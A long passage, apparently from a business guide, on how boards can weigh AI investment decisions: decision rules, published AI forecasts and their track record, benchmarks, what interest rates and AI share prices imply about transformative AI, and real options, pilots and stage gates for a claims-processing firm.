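Regret, in the sense the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the gap between what a choice earns in a scenario and what the best choice would have earned. If progress is fast, staged investment earns 60 when going all-in would have earned 150, so its regret is 90. If progress is slow, going all-in loses 80 when holding back would have earned 20, so its regret is 100. Under the minimax regret rule, a board picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

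Holding back loses under both rules. Of the other two options, all-in has the higher expected value (40 against 35), but staged has the smaller maximum regret (90 against 100). If the chance of steady progress stays at one in three and the chance of slow progress rises from 33% to just over 36%, staged has the higher expected value too. An executive who argues for all-in on these numbers is therefore claiming to know the probability of slow progress to within about three percentage points, and nobody knows it that precisely.

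An equally weighted average depends on how the strategy team has divided the future into scenarios. If it splits slow progress into a stall and a slowdown, with the same profits in each, slow progress gets half the weight. The average for all-in then drops to 10 and for staged only to 27.5. That split doesn't change the regrets, but they depend on which options are being compared. Suppose a banker proposes a reckless acquisition that would earn −150, 20 or 180. No one would choose it, yet it raises the best result under fast progress to 180. The largest regret for staged becomes 120 while all-in stays at 100, so all-in becomes the choice under the regret rule. Directors should therefore ask who chose the scenarios behind an average and the options behind a regret figure.

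Expected value is the better rule when a company has evidence for its weights, makes many bets that are largely independent, and can survive the worst result. Ten AI projects may not be independent bets, because slow AI progress would hurt all of them. Minimax regret is easier to defend for one large decision that is hard to reverse and whose probabilities are mostly guesswork. But it ignores probability, so a one-in-a-thousand scenario can determine the choice. Neither rule accounts for bankruptcy, so going all-in is not an option if an $80 million loss would let lenders take over the company.

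A good sign can settle the argument. Suppose the directors start with equal weights and think a rival's bid below $30 has an 80% chance of appearing by mid-2027 if progress is fast, 40% if it is steady and 10% if it is slow. If the bid appears, the chance of fast progress rises to 62%, and all-in averages $102 million against $50 million for staged. If it doesn't, slow progress becomes the likeliest at 53%, and all-in averages a loss of $7 million against a profit of $24 million. (A firm that can enlarge a staged investment after seeing the sign gets some extra value from waiting, which the table leaves out.)

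### Published futures and what happened

Companies can borrow scenarios that others have published, but these differ in kind, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast one path in detail. A fictional developer automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, during 2027. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for superintelligence. Their medians, the dates they thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after, ranged from 2028 to 2031. A planner who took 2027 as the forecast's central estimate was misreading it.

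Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around a new technology. Their theory is about how quickly companies adopt AI, so a model's record test score is only weak evidence against it.

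Official sets of AI scenarios make no forecast. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four futures, from stalled to accelerated progress. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five, from a slowdown to a take-off, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Events are very likely to fall inside a set that runs from one extreme to the other, so it deserves little credit when they do. It is more useful as a checklist of futures that a company's own planners have overlooked.

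In late 2025 the two rival camps wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Both thought AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 yet still fail to book a flight in 2029. Both expected early 2029 to look much like the present, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. A board that based its plans on these shared views would have seemed prudent.

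Part of what both camps expected held up for less than a year. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with what the camps expected, although mathematics may be a special case because a proof is easier to check than a theory in biology.

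*AI 2027* looked somewhat too fast for most of this time. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90% by August. Both assessments come from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, but a separate count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), also gave a mixed result in April, with 27 of 53 predictions confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track.

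Then in November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in a report that research at Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's own contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the report, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had told investors it "may imminently meet". The estimate covers one developer and has a wide range, but it gives companies that had dismissed the fast scenario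 as science fiction a reason to reconsider it.

Narayanan disagrees about what such acceleration means. He points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. He expects the same elsewhere, because people still do the work between tasks, which no one can specify well enough to hand over to AI. His position has held up better on the economy than on science. Todd (2026), who believes AI will advance quickly, concedes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has had no large effect so far on GDP or employment.

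The official scenarios remain possible because they describe 2030. Progress could still stall, but it would do so at a much higher level than the OECD saw in February. A company that plans for slow progress should therefore no longer assume that AI will stay as it was then.

### Reading capability signals

Boards will hear about AI progress mostly through test scores. METR's measure of task length, or time horizon, is among the most influential. Researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then estimate the task length at which an AI model's success rate falls to 50%, or to 80% in a stricter version. Most forecasters on one expert panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached that length in April, according to Todd.

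For a five-year plan, the growth rate of the time horizon matters more than its current length. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that two of them cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. A horizon that doubles every 5.5 months grows about 93-fold in three years, while one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. An 80% horizon of three hours also means that the model fails one in five tasks of that length, and the tasks are in software, where success is unusually easy to check. No one knows which horizon would let a developer replace its programmers, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

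The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on work that is closer to what companies buy. It gives them freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

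The value of a 41.3% success rate to a company depends partly on the cost of checking the AI's work. Suppose a project costs $1,000 when a freelancer does it, and an attempt by AI costs $20 plus $100 for a person to check it. If the work fails the check, the freelancer does the project after all. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average cost is $1,095, which is more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, it is $707. The company breaks even at 12%, so the first fourfold improvement in the score would have saved it nothing, while later gains would save it a lot. If the check takes longer and costs $400, the average is $1,007 even at 41.3%, and the company again saves nothing. Many companies therefore need to find out their own checking costs, which no benchmark provides.

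Consistency is a separate problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A claims firm that tested its AI only once on each type of claim could easily miss cases that the AI gets right on some tries but not others. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy (noted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

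Benchmarks also leave out work that is hard to grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since August. The results still fit Narayanan's argument that people have to specify what AI does.

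A high score can also be uninformative because the test has become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now master in months tests meant to last for years, after which the score barely moves, however fast AI is improving. A company can make a more durable test from its own records. The claims firm could run each new model several times on 500 closed cases and record the share of cases it gets right on every run, what checking its work costs, and which errors would have reached a customer.

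### How accurate forecasts and scenarios have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

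The leaders of AI developers erred the other way, predicting progress slightly too early. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. A CFO can use this estimate to adjust developers' claims about what models will be able to do, but not to predict how long the company's own staff will take to adopt them.

Forecasts have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now. The State of AI Report, an annual review, rates 33 of its own 69 predictions as correct and 13 as partly correct. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), which graded an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, found three predictions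 on track and one clearly wrong, with the rest still open. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. A company that had relied on it would have overestimated its dependence on a few suppliers.

Serious forecasters also change their minds faster than companies revise their plans. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a developer's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expected AI that could replace a developer's researchers, a harder task, in 2027. A company that copies one date into a five-year plan may have to rewrite the plan within a quarter. It could instead decide in advance which revisions would make it reopen the plan, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which puts an earlier question to the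 same panel again, is a convenient place to look for them. (Share prices and interest rates contain forecasts too, of a less explicit kind.)

The evidence on scenario planning is thinner, because few researchers have compared companies that use it with similar ones that don't. Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013) reports an experiment in which a scenario exercise made management students less susceptible to the way a decision was worded. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that companies that plan this way earn more.

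Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would break off relations with it. Another group estimated the chance of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that after experts worked through scenarios for the future of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded experts were the most affected. The claims firm's directors would benefit from writing down their probabilities before the scenario workshop and checking afterwards that their new ones still add up to 100%.

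## What interest rates and share prices say about advanced AI

Market prices are worth consulting about AI because investors who misjudge it lose money, while forecasters lose only some reputation. Long-term government bonds are a better place to start than AI shares. They pay the same amount whichever AI company succeeds, so their price depends mostly on how much people want money later compared with now.

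### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone. If people believed that AI would make them three times richer by 2040, an extra dollar would matter less to them then than it does today, so many would save less or borrow more, and rates would have to rise to attract enough lenders. Rates would also have to rise if people believed that AI would probably kill everyone by 2040, because they would see little point in saving.

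The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\sigma^2$$

Here $r$ is the yearly real interest rate on a safe loan. Time preference, $\rho$, is the rate at which people discount the future because it comes later, and $\delta$ is the yearly probability of extinction. Consumption per person grows at an expected yearly rate of $\mu$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that growth, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The symbol $\theta$ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. At $\theta = 1$, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. The last term is negative because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be.

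This example assumes that $\rho$ = 1%, $\theta$ = 1 and $\sigma$ is small enough to ignore. If people expect growth of 1.5% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 1% + 1.5%, or 2.5%. If they expect growth of 10% instead, the rate is 11%. If they expect growth of 1.5% but a 5% chance of extinction every year, the rate is 1% + 5% + 1.5%, or 7.5%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that lifts growth above 30% a year, which would put the rate above 31%.

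These figures depend heavily on $\theta$, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, growth of 10% implies a real rate of anywhere from 6% to 51%. Uncertainty also matters: if AI made growth so erratic that $\sigma$ reached 20%, the last term would lower the 11% rate by two percentage points.

Chow and colleagues show that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster growth. In surveys covering 89 countries, real rates also tended to be higher when forecasters expected more growth. (Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, found a weak or even negative link.) But the survey analysis leaves out rounds in which expected growth jumped by more than half a percentage point, so using it to predict the effect of transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

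### Where real rates stand

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, up 1.06 percentage points in a year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). At that yield, and with the same assumptions, the formula gives growth of about 1.9% a year, which is not unusual.

A ten-year yield near 3% is compatible with investors seeing a chance of transformative AI that a board should take seriously. Suppose they think there is a one-in-ten chance that growth jumps to 10% after five years and otherwise stays at 1.5%. The ten-year rate would then rise only from 2.5% to about 2.85%, because the jump is unlikely and affects only half of the bond's life. A yield near 3% does, however, count against the view that most investors expect explosive growth by the early 2030s.

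The rise in yields over the past year doesn't show that investors have changed their minds about growth either. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that 30-year US real yields were near 18-year highs. One cause was borrowing for AI. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and buyers wanted higher returns to absorb them. This borrowing shows that the companies want to build data centres, but it is little evidence of whether bond buyers expect to be rich in 2040. The US government was also borrowing about 6% of GDP, and markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (Axios, 2026) also cites worries about inflation and the Federal Reserve's credibility.

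### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of yields, so economists have looked at how yields change when there is news about AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured US government bond yields before and after 15 releases by five AI developers in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days, whereas they should have risen if the news had raised expectations of growth or extinction. Andrews and Farboodi suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both.

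Andrews and Farboodi have since enlarged the study and softened that reading. Their working paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026) covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They dropped the Chinese developer DeepSeek and kept Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields still fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and the fall lasted about six weeks.

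The revision also compares the change in yields around each release with the change in a running estimate of when "general artificial intelligence" will arrive. The estimate comes from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. The estimated date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only in the first group. So bond yields fell when AI progress looked faster than expected, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts if faster progress means more growth or more danger.

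To test whether the changes could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often they produced changes as large. For all 30 releases together, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability was about 4% using 15 trading days on each side of a release and 13% using 30. For the 17 good-news releases, it was 0.7% and 4%. A second test, which makes weaker assumptions about how developers time their releases, gave less clear results. Two of the models came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out that date, or any other single date, changes the result little, but leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates makes it statistically insignificant.

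The implied changes in investors' beliefs are also implausible. The simplest model, with $\theta$ = 2, implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over the 30 releases. Investors would have had to stop expecting most of the economy's ordinary growth during three years of rapid AI progress and booming share prices.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026, first posted in December 2025) is a replication that adds more open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The sample has 47 releases, 23 of them open. Thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 days before it. Around open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. Across all releases combined, the effect is close to zero.

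The fall around closed releases is the firmer of the two results, since the rise around open ones is harder to distinguish from the trend in some tests. Open and closed models use much the same technology, so a difference between them would suggest that investors care about who gains from AI or who has to borrow to use it. It could also mean that something else coincided with the releases. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which is the split that matters most in the July 2026 revision.

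PIMCO, a large bond manager, did a simpler version of the exercise and put it next to the overall trend. It looked at the real rate that markets expect for the five years starting five years from now. On 43 release days since January 2023 that rate fell by about one percentage point in total, yet over the whole period it rose by about one point. Whatever the releases did, other forces outweighed it. (PIMCO concludes that AI may be good for bonds, which is also what it sells.)

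### Doubt, inattention or a wrong model

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gave two possible explanations for why real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time. Either investors had good reason to think transformative AI was decades away, or they were badly underestimating it.

The argument that investors doubt transformative AI is coming rests on how much money is at stake. Government bonds are among the most heavily traded assets in the world, and anyone who is sure that rates will soar can profit by betting against these bonds. The level of yields fits this explanation quite well. The studies of model releases fit it less well, because investors who dismissed transformative AI would have little reason to react to a new model.

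Investors could be overlooking advanced AI because betting on it is less attractive than it looks. An investor who correctly expects advanced AI in 2033 may run out of money or clients by 2029. One who correctly expects extinction can profit only if rates rise beforehand, and then has little time to spend the money. A CFO who believes the market is wrong can act on that view more easily, by borrowing long-term at fixed rates. If real rates later jump to 11%, a 20-year loan taken out at 3% will look very cheap. But if AI progress stalls and rates fall, the company will have overpaid for years, so the decision needs testing against several scenarios, like any other investment.

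The third possibility is that the formula leaves out something important, and economists have suggested several candidates, including inequality. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may end up poorer, so they save more even as the economy grows faster.

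Another possible explanation is that investors expect AI to improve the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and, if markets fully priced it in, cut yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Good news about AI would then lower yields even if investors were no more pessimistic about growth. But Andrews and Farboodi note that the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. If safer government debt were the main explanation, that price should have fallen.

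Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) reproduces Nicholas Decker's more basic objection that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI leads to a treatment in 2040 that adds 20 healthy years to a life, people may want a lot of money in 2040 and save for it now. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between interest rates and growth, but not the link between interest rates and extinction.

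For the release studies, the most likely explanation seems to be that the model is wrong, since investors are unlikely to lose faith in growth mainly when AI does better than expected. But a theory with this many assumptions can explain almost anything. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicted the opposite of Maresca's later paper. In the 2025 paper, households compete to own a share of future AI wealth, and one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. If one economist can reach both answers from defensible assumptions within about a year, a board should not treat low rates as proof that transformative AI is far off, or rising rates as a sign that it is near.

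### AI shares as insurance

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, even without trying to predict which companies will win. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy for ever, and we ignore extinction and the extra return that investors want for risk, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by $r - \mu$, the interest rate minus the growth rate. With $\theta$ = 1 and $\rho$ = 1%, that gap is always 1%, so the share is worth 100 times its dividend however fast the economy grows. With $\theta$ = 2, a rise in growth from 1.5% to 10% cuts the multiple from 40 to about 9, so expecting an AI boom could in principle lower share prices across the whole market.

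Investors could still pay high prices for shares in AI companies, even without much optimism, because the shares offer some insurance against losses from AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models an investor who fears that a sudden leap in AI will make the economy richer but leave them poorer, for instance by destroying the value of their work. The investor can't buy into the private companies and founders' stakes that would gain the most. Listed AI shares are the nearest substitute, so the investor pays extra for them, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected loss.

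In the model's main example, the leap raises total consumption by half but halves the investor's share of it, leaving the investor 25% poorer. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. At the same time, AI companies' dividends jump to 3.2 times their old level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1%, the multiples are almost the same, at 10.4 and 9.8.

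Extinction risk makes this insurance less valuable, because a payout is worthless if nobody survives to collect it. If one leap in five kills everyone, AI shares fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, while other shares fall only from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares then trade at about 1.7 times the valuation of other shares, down from about twice. A fall in AI share prices could therefore mean that investors have become more afraid of AI.

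AI agents wrote everything in the paper except the preface, where Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, lists its faults. These include an incorrect result about when people would want to block AI development, though the pricing argument doesn't depend on it. The paper shows only that insurance could double the price of AI shares under numbers chosen for illustration. It doesn't measure how much of today's prices comes from insurance and how much from expected profits. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much around the 30 releases, except briefly beforehand, so the stock market offers little help in separating the two.

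Some companies might see AI shares as insurance. The claims-processing firm from the scenario exercise, for example, could in theory buy some to insure against the $120 million it would lose in 2030 if it held back and AI advanced quickly. But its shareholders can buy AI shares themselves, and its employees need the insurance more than its shareholders do.

### Using this in an investment appraisal

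Market prices can't provide a reliable probability of transformative AI, so a CFO is better off forecasting cash flows separately for each AI scenario, then averaging or comparing the results as the board prefers. The common alternative is to add a few points to the discount rate "for AI risk". This lowers the valuation of every project, including those that would gain from faster AI, and it reduces the value of distant cash flows most, even if the risk falls within the next three years.

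It also invites double counting. Suppose a product earns $10 million a year for ten years, the discount rate is 8%, and each year there is a 10% chance that an AI competitor permanently wipes the product out. Without that risk, the product would be worth $67 million. Multiplying each year's earnings by the chance that the product still exists lowers the value to $42 million. Discounting the full $10 million a year at 20% gives the same answer, because 1.08 divided by 0.9 is 1.2. If one analyst reduces the cash flows and another, unaware of this, raises the rate from 8% to 18%, the estimate drops to $30 million. The company would then turn down a chance to buy the product for $35 million, even though it is worth $42 million.

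Market yields can also create this overlap. A discount rate based on current bond yields already includes any effect AI has had on those yields, whether through borrowing or through investors' beliefs. Adding a further AI premium is justified only if it reflects something those yields don't already include.

Interest rates should still differ between scenarios if economic growth does. Suppose a company plans for AI to lift growth to 10% and expects to collect $100 million in 2036. That payment is worth $78 million today at a real discount rate of 2.5%, but only $35 million at the 11% that the formula gives for such a boom. A plan that combines revenue from a boom with today's interest rate is therefore probably too optimistic. Because rates fall during a boom in Maresca's later model, a careful CFO would test both higher and lower rates to see whether the decision changes.

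Share prices need similar care. For the transformer maker that sells half its output to builders of data centres, signed contracts and customers' budgets are better evidence of future orders than rising AI shares. If investors are buying those shares partly as insurance against a leap in AI that has a 1% chance of happening each year, the orders may never come in the 99% of cases where the leap doesn't happen.

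### What extinction does to an NPV

An asset that earns $10 million a year forever is worth $143 million at a discount rate of 7%. A 2% yearly risk of human extinction has roughly the same effect as adding two percentage points to the discount rate, which would reduce the asset's value by $32 million, to $111 million.

The arithmetic is right, but NPV includes only the cash that the owners would lose. A 2% yearly risk that everyone dies adds up to a 64% chance over 50 years. A 2% yearly risk that a regulator bans the product would lower the asset's value by the same $32 million, though nobody would die. A company following the NPV rule would not spend $40 million to remove either risk.

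Discounting also makes a distant catastrophe look small. At a 7% discount rate, a catastrophe that is certain to happen in 50 years would reduce the asset's $143 million value by only about $5 million, less than a sixth of the loss from the 2% yearly risk. A board that wants to know whether a project makes a catastrophe more likely will have to ask that directly, because the NPV can stay positive even if the project raises the odds a lot.

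## When and how much to invest in AI

The usual NPV rule compares buying an AI system today with never buying it. Most companies could also buy it next year, when they will know more about what AI can do, what it costs and what regulators allow.

### What waiting is worth

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, enlarge, delay or abandon an investment after learning more. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) explains why this right has value, which a company gives up when it invests. Waiting is valuable when the company can delay, doesn't know what the project will earn and can't get its money back once it has invested.

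Suppose the claims firm from the scenario exercise could rebuild its business around AI agents for $100 million. In a year, a regulator will decide whether AI may refuse claims without human approval. If the answer is yes, the project will prove to be worth $180 million, and if it is no, $60 million. The firm thinks both answers are equally likely and uses a discount rate of 10%. In millions of dollars, investing now is worth

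$$\frac{0.5 \times 180 + 0.5 \times 60}{1.1} - 100 = 9.1$$

This is positive, so the NPV rule says to go ahead. But a firm that waits will invest only if the answer is yes, which is worth

$$\frac{0.5 \times (180 - 100)}{1.1} = 36.4$$

Waiting is therefore worth $27.3 million more. About $18 million of that comes from not paying $100 million for a project worth $60 million, and the other $9 million from keeping the money for another year. *Real Options*, a book on investment in telecommunications, calls the plain NPV plus the value of such choices the "expanded" NPV.

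The example assumes that starting late doesn't reduce the project's value. If competitors sign up the best insurers in the meantime, the project will be worth less even if the answer is yes. Waiting is still the better choice unless the delay cuts the good outcome from $180 million to $120 million, at which point both choices are worth $9.1 million. An executive who says the company "can't afford to wait" is claiming that the delay would cut the good outcome below $120 million, and should be able to defend that estimate.

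Waiting is also worth much less if the firm can undo the investment. If it could recover the full $100 million when the answer turned out to be no, investing now would be worth $27.3 million, and two-thirds of the advantage of waiting would disappear. A software subscription with a month's notice is almost that easy to undo, but dismissing 2,000 claims handlers is not, because the firm would struggle to hire them back.

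### Paying to find out

The firm can learn the regulator's decision by waiting, but it can answer other questions, such as how much checking the AI's work needs, only by trying it. Suppose a $10 million pilot would show within a year whether the project is worth $180 million or $60 million, and would also keep the firm's place with insurers who want AI. Compared with doing nothing, the pilot would be worth $36.4 million before its cost and $26.4 million after it. If the firm could learn the same thing by waiting, the pilot would be the better choice only if delay reduced the $180 million outcome to less than $158 million.

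Few pilots give a definite answer. If this one is right 80% of the time, both when the investment would succeed and when it would fail, it is worth $15.5 million. If its accuracy is below about 68%, the firm would do better to skip the pilot and invest immediately. A pilot that uses the easiest claims and the most enthusiastic staff could easily be that unreliable, because it would nearly always show success, even if the investment would fail.

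A pilot can also teach a company how to use AI. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares deploying, piloting and waiting while AI keeps improving. In that model, deploying now is worth

$$D = A k m_0 - I + \delta A (k + d)\,[\,m_0 + \rho(\mu - m_0)\,]$$

The first two terms are this year's benefit minus the cost, $I$. The benefit depends on how important the task is ($A$), how good the company is at using AI ($k$) and how good AI is today ($m_0$). The last term is next year's benefit, discounted by the factor $\delta$. By then the company has learned something from running the system ($d$), and the expected quality of AI has risen to $\mu$. The system captures only a share $\rho$ of that improvement, because the company designed it around an older model.

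A company that waits, or that pays for a pilot to raise its $k$, deploys next year only if the AI available then makes it worthwhile. In Tewari's main example, deployment costs 2 units and AI improves by an expected 80%. If the system captures a fifth of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If it captures four-fifths, deploying now is worth 0.36 and is the best choice. Deploying now and running a pilot are worth the same when the system captures about 48%.

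Faster progress can then be a reason to postpone a full rollout. When the expected improvement rises from 80% to 140%, the value of deploying a system that captures a fifth of it rises only to 0.02, while the value of the pilot rises to 0.73. The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model's main example also leaves out competitors and assumes that the pilot teaches something useful. Tewari warns that a company may learn little of lasting use from a pilot built around one AI model's current interface. Knowing which claims need human judgment and how to measure a good decision would still be useful after a change of supplier.

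### Stage gates

A stage gate is a point at which a project loses its funding unless it meets conditions that the board set in advance. For the claims firm, the gates might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

| Stage | Budget | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week test on 500 closed claims | $0.5 million | AI gets at least 90% right on every run | It gets under 75% right after one round of fixes |
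| Nine-month live pilot with one insurer | $9.5 million | Cost per claim, including checking, falls from $36 to $32, and the regulator says yes | Cost stays above $35, or the regulator says no |
| First two offices, one year | $40 million | Both offices reach $32 | Either office is still above $36 |
| Remaining offices | $60 million | Each new office follows the first two | Two offices in a row miss their target |

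If a result falls between the two thresholds, the board could grant one extension with its own budget and end date. Without such a limit, a pilot that always seems close to succeeding can run for years. Someone outside the project should measure the results, since the people who run a pilot rarely recommend ending it. At each gate, the board should ignore what it has already spent. If the remaining offices would cost $60 million and bring in $50 million, the $50 million already spent is no reason to continue.

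The gates also affect how much the firm has to set aside. At the start, it expects to spend $10 million on the test and pilot and has an even chance of spending another $100 million, so its expected spending is $60 million. But if all goes well it will need $110 million, and it earns only $40 million a year. If its lenders would refuse the last $60 million, the firm is paying for an option it can't use.

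### What companies have gained from AI so far

By the beginning of 2026, most companies had seen little measurable gain from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on jobs. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years (2.25% in the US). Three central banks and a university, none of which had AI services to sell, ran the surveys. The results are still executives' estimates, and the executives personally used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

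*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 US executives and found productivity gains that varied by sector. The two surveys are compatible, since the average gain can be positive even if nine firms in ten gain nothing.

Studies that use company accounts depend less on executives' impressions. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adopting AI raised output per worker at European firms by 4%, without job losses. Medium and large firms gained the most, and the gains depended on firms also spending on software, data and training. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the increase to more capital per worker, so part of the 4% has to pay for that capital.

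At a 10% discount rate, the claims firm would have to gain about $16 million a year for ten years to recover $100 million. That is 4% of its $400 million revenue, so a gain of the size found in Europe would only just repay the project, before any extra running costs. A gain of 1.4% would bring in $5.6 million a year. These averages include many firms that use AI lightly, so they don't rule out a much larger gain from a complete rebuild. But whoever proposes the rebuild has to explain why this firm will do several times better than most.

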